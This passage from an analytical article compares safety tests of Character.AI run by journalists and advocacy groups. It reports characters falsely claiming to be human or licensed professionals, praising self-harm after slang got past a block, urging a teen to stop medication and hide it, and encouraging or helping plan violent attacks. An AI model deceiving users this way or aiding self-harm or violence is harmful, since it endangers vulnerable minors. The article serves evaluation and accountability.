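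The same transcripts support Segall's finding that a character claimed to be human. Her report may rest on a single psychologist character, whereas ParentsTogether Action got such claims from several characters, including a dermatologist. One therapist character told the 13-year-old persona that it was a real person with years of training and a degree in economics. Economics is an odd qualification for a therapist, and the model seems to have made it up. Another character, whose profile called it a therapist, denied being one and said it was a human woman named Charlotte.

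It is less clear how many characters claimed to be real people. ParentsTogether Action counts these claims under emotional manipulation and gives no separate total. It reports that "several" characters made them, but Jenny Radesky, the pediatrician who advised the project, is quoted as saying that "almost every" one did. Readers could settle the matter by checking the published transcripts.

In an earlier assessment, from April 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media worked with a Stanford medical school lab to examine Character.AI and three other companion chatbot services. According to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots*, the chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of any age and encouraged risky behavior such as running away from home. The Markup doesn't give the number of chats or say which service produced which reply, so the assessment is better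 evidence about the risks of companion chatbots in general than about Character.AI in particular.

All these groups wanted something from lawmakers or the company. Common Sense Media was backing two California bills on chatbots at the time, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative wanted Character.AI limited to adults, and the two consumer groups wanted new laws on false credentials. Campaigners have a strong incentive to lead with the worst replies they get, so there is more reason to distrust their summaries than their transcripts.

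### Self-harm

Segall's team saw no crisis resource after a statement about suicide. In the ParentsTogether Action test, the app did better at first. The tester playing a 13-year-old tried to tell a character based on Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, that she was hurting herself. The app blocked the message and offered a helpline. She then used a common slang term for self-harm, and the character replied that it sounded nice.

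In another dangerous exchange, which involved no talk of self-harm, the same persona told a *Star Wars* character that she took medication for depression. The character said she was too young, was the first to suggest that she stop taking it, and coached her on hiding this from her parents.

Kentucky's attorney general has made more serious allegations. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that a newly unredacted version of the state's complaint describes chats from 2025, some allegedly involving children, in which characters told users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi couldn't get similar replies, but he tested after the company had added more safety measures, so his result is weak evidence about how the characters behaved in 2025.

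Reuters cautioned that the origin of the chats in the complaint is unclear. The chats are records of actual harm if children wrote the users' side. If investigators wrote it, the chats are another hands-on test, and readers would need to know how hard the investigators pushed the characters.

### Threats of violence

Segall's school bully test was an early sign of a problem that others later documented at length. In December 2024, Futurism's testers used an account with a stated age of 14 to type plain threats to attack a school, and the app did nothing. In the ParentsTogether Action test, the 15-year-old persona told a character based on the football player Patrick Mahomes that he wanted to take his gun to school, and the character replied that this "might be a bad look."

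CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, ran a more systematic test in November and December 2025. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports a total of more than 700 responses from ten chatbots. The testers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and used 18 scenarios that included school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings.

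According to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, they asked four questions in each conversation. The questions began with signs of a troubled mind, moved on to past attacks, and ended with requests for information about targets and weapons. Every chatbot was asked the same things, so the results can be compared fairly, which isn't true of any of the other tests. But the final questions asked for the dangerous information outright, so the results measure how readily a chatbot complied, not how often it would bring up violence itself.

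Character.AI helped with targets and weapons 83.3 percent of the time, according to CNN's figures. If that covers two questions in each of 18 scenarios, it helped in 30 of 36 answers. Futurism called Character.AI the worst offender of the ten chatbots, but the assistance rates don't support this. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* gives 100 percent for Perplexity and 97 percent for Meta AI.

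Character.AI stood out because its characters encouraged violence. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports seven cases in which a character urged violence, and in six of those it also helped with the planning. For example, when the American "boy" asked how to punish a senator for his crimes, the character suggested beating him up, before any request about weapons.

The result is harder to judge because Security Management doesn't name the character the testers used, and a hot-tempered one would presumably encourage violence more readily than a calm one. Character.AI also closed open-ended chat to minors on November 25, partway through the test period, so the testers must have finished with it before then, given an older age, or found a way past the ban.

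### Why do similar characters stay online?

Segall's bully was an ordinary character that gave a bad reply, while Futurism looked at characters that were objectionable from the start. Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) describes one user with more than 20 public characters, almost all modeled on young murderers. Five imitated the Sandy Hook school shooter. Futurism reported three of the five to Character.AI, which removed those three but left the other two and the user's account online.

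Character.AI told Forbes in January 2025 that the characters in Futurism's story had been removed. That month, it emailed the supposed 14-year-old an invitation to return to a character that reenacted a real school shooting in Belgrade and listed the victims' first names. After Futurism asked about it, the company deactivated the character but left up others that the same creator had made about the massacre.

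In March 2025, lawyers for Setzer's mother ran a simple search and found several characters imitating her dead son, Fortune (2025) reports. The characters offered calls in a clone of his voice, according to a statement from her legal team in Futurism's *Insult to Injury*. Later that year, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London, reported on a character modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In March 2026, Futurism again found characters based on mass killers through a keyword search, including 24 hosted by one account.

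The site's design explains much of this. Each character is a separate entry, so deleting one does not affect another user's version of the same person. The creator can also quickly make a replacement unless the company suspends them.

Character.AI told Forbes that users created hundreds of thousands of characters every day, and that it relied on user reports, its own checks and blocklists of forbidden terms (*Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots*, 2025). If users made 200,000 characters a day, one in a thousand broke the rules, and the checks caught 95 percent of those, ten would still get through each day, or more than 3,600 a year.

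Blocklists also miss characters with vague titles. Futurism found simulations of real shootings under names like "Texas School."

But volume doesn't excuse every failure. Many of the characters Futurism found in 2026, more than a year after its first report, used the killers' names and photographs. A blocklist of those names, checked against both new and existing characters, should have caught them. The company seems to have treated each report as a complaint about particular characters instead of searching for the rest.

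Peter Langman, a psychologist who studies school shootings, told Futurism that a chatbot wouldn't cause an attack but might "lower the threshold" for someone already heading toward one. Researchers writing for GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, warn against overstating the link between these characters and real violence, and suggest that many users are acting out of morbid curiosity.

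### What do teenagers use the characters for?

A 2026 study of 2,236 Discord posts by teenagers describes how they use chatbots for comfort, creative projects and play. It helps balance all these tests because nobody was trying to provoke a bad reply.

The study doesn't contradict the tests. Teenagers who post about a chatbot probably like it more than most, and their posts contain what they chose to share rather than a full record of what the characters said. Someone who found a therapist character comforting may also have believed the credentials it claimed. Still, the posts are a good reason not to assume that ParentsTogether Action's rate applies to a typical teenager's use.

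### The tests side by side

Segall's tests are the earliest in the table below, though Garcia's side had run its own tests that summer. Segall was early to report the psychologist character's false claim to have training and another character's encouragement of a school attack. Hengesbach and Winters documented false credentials better, with profile texts and long extracts, and ParentsTogether Action did the same for characters' claims to be human. CNN and CCDH had the best design for testing threats of violence.

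| Tester | Date | Stated age of account | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segall's team | October 2024 | Not published | Unknown number of chats, mostly with one psychologist character | Claims to be medically trained and human; no crisis resource |
| Futurism | December 2024 to March 2026 | 14 in the first two reports | Dozens of characters found by searching | Characters modeled on school shooters, with similar ones left up after removals |
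| Common Sense Media and Stanford | April 2025 | Not given by The Markup | Four companion chatbot services | Sexual role-play and encouragement of risky behavior |
| ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative | September 2025 | 13 to 15 | 50 characters, about 50 hours | 669 harmful replies, under a broad definition |
| CNN and CCDH | November to December 2025 | 13 | Ten chatbots, 18 scenarios | Character.AI helped 83.3 percent of the time and encouraged violence in seven cases |
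| Hengesbach and Winters | January 2026 | Adult | Five characters, one long chat each | One false license claim; two plans for stopping medication |
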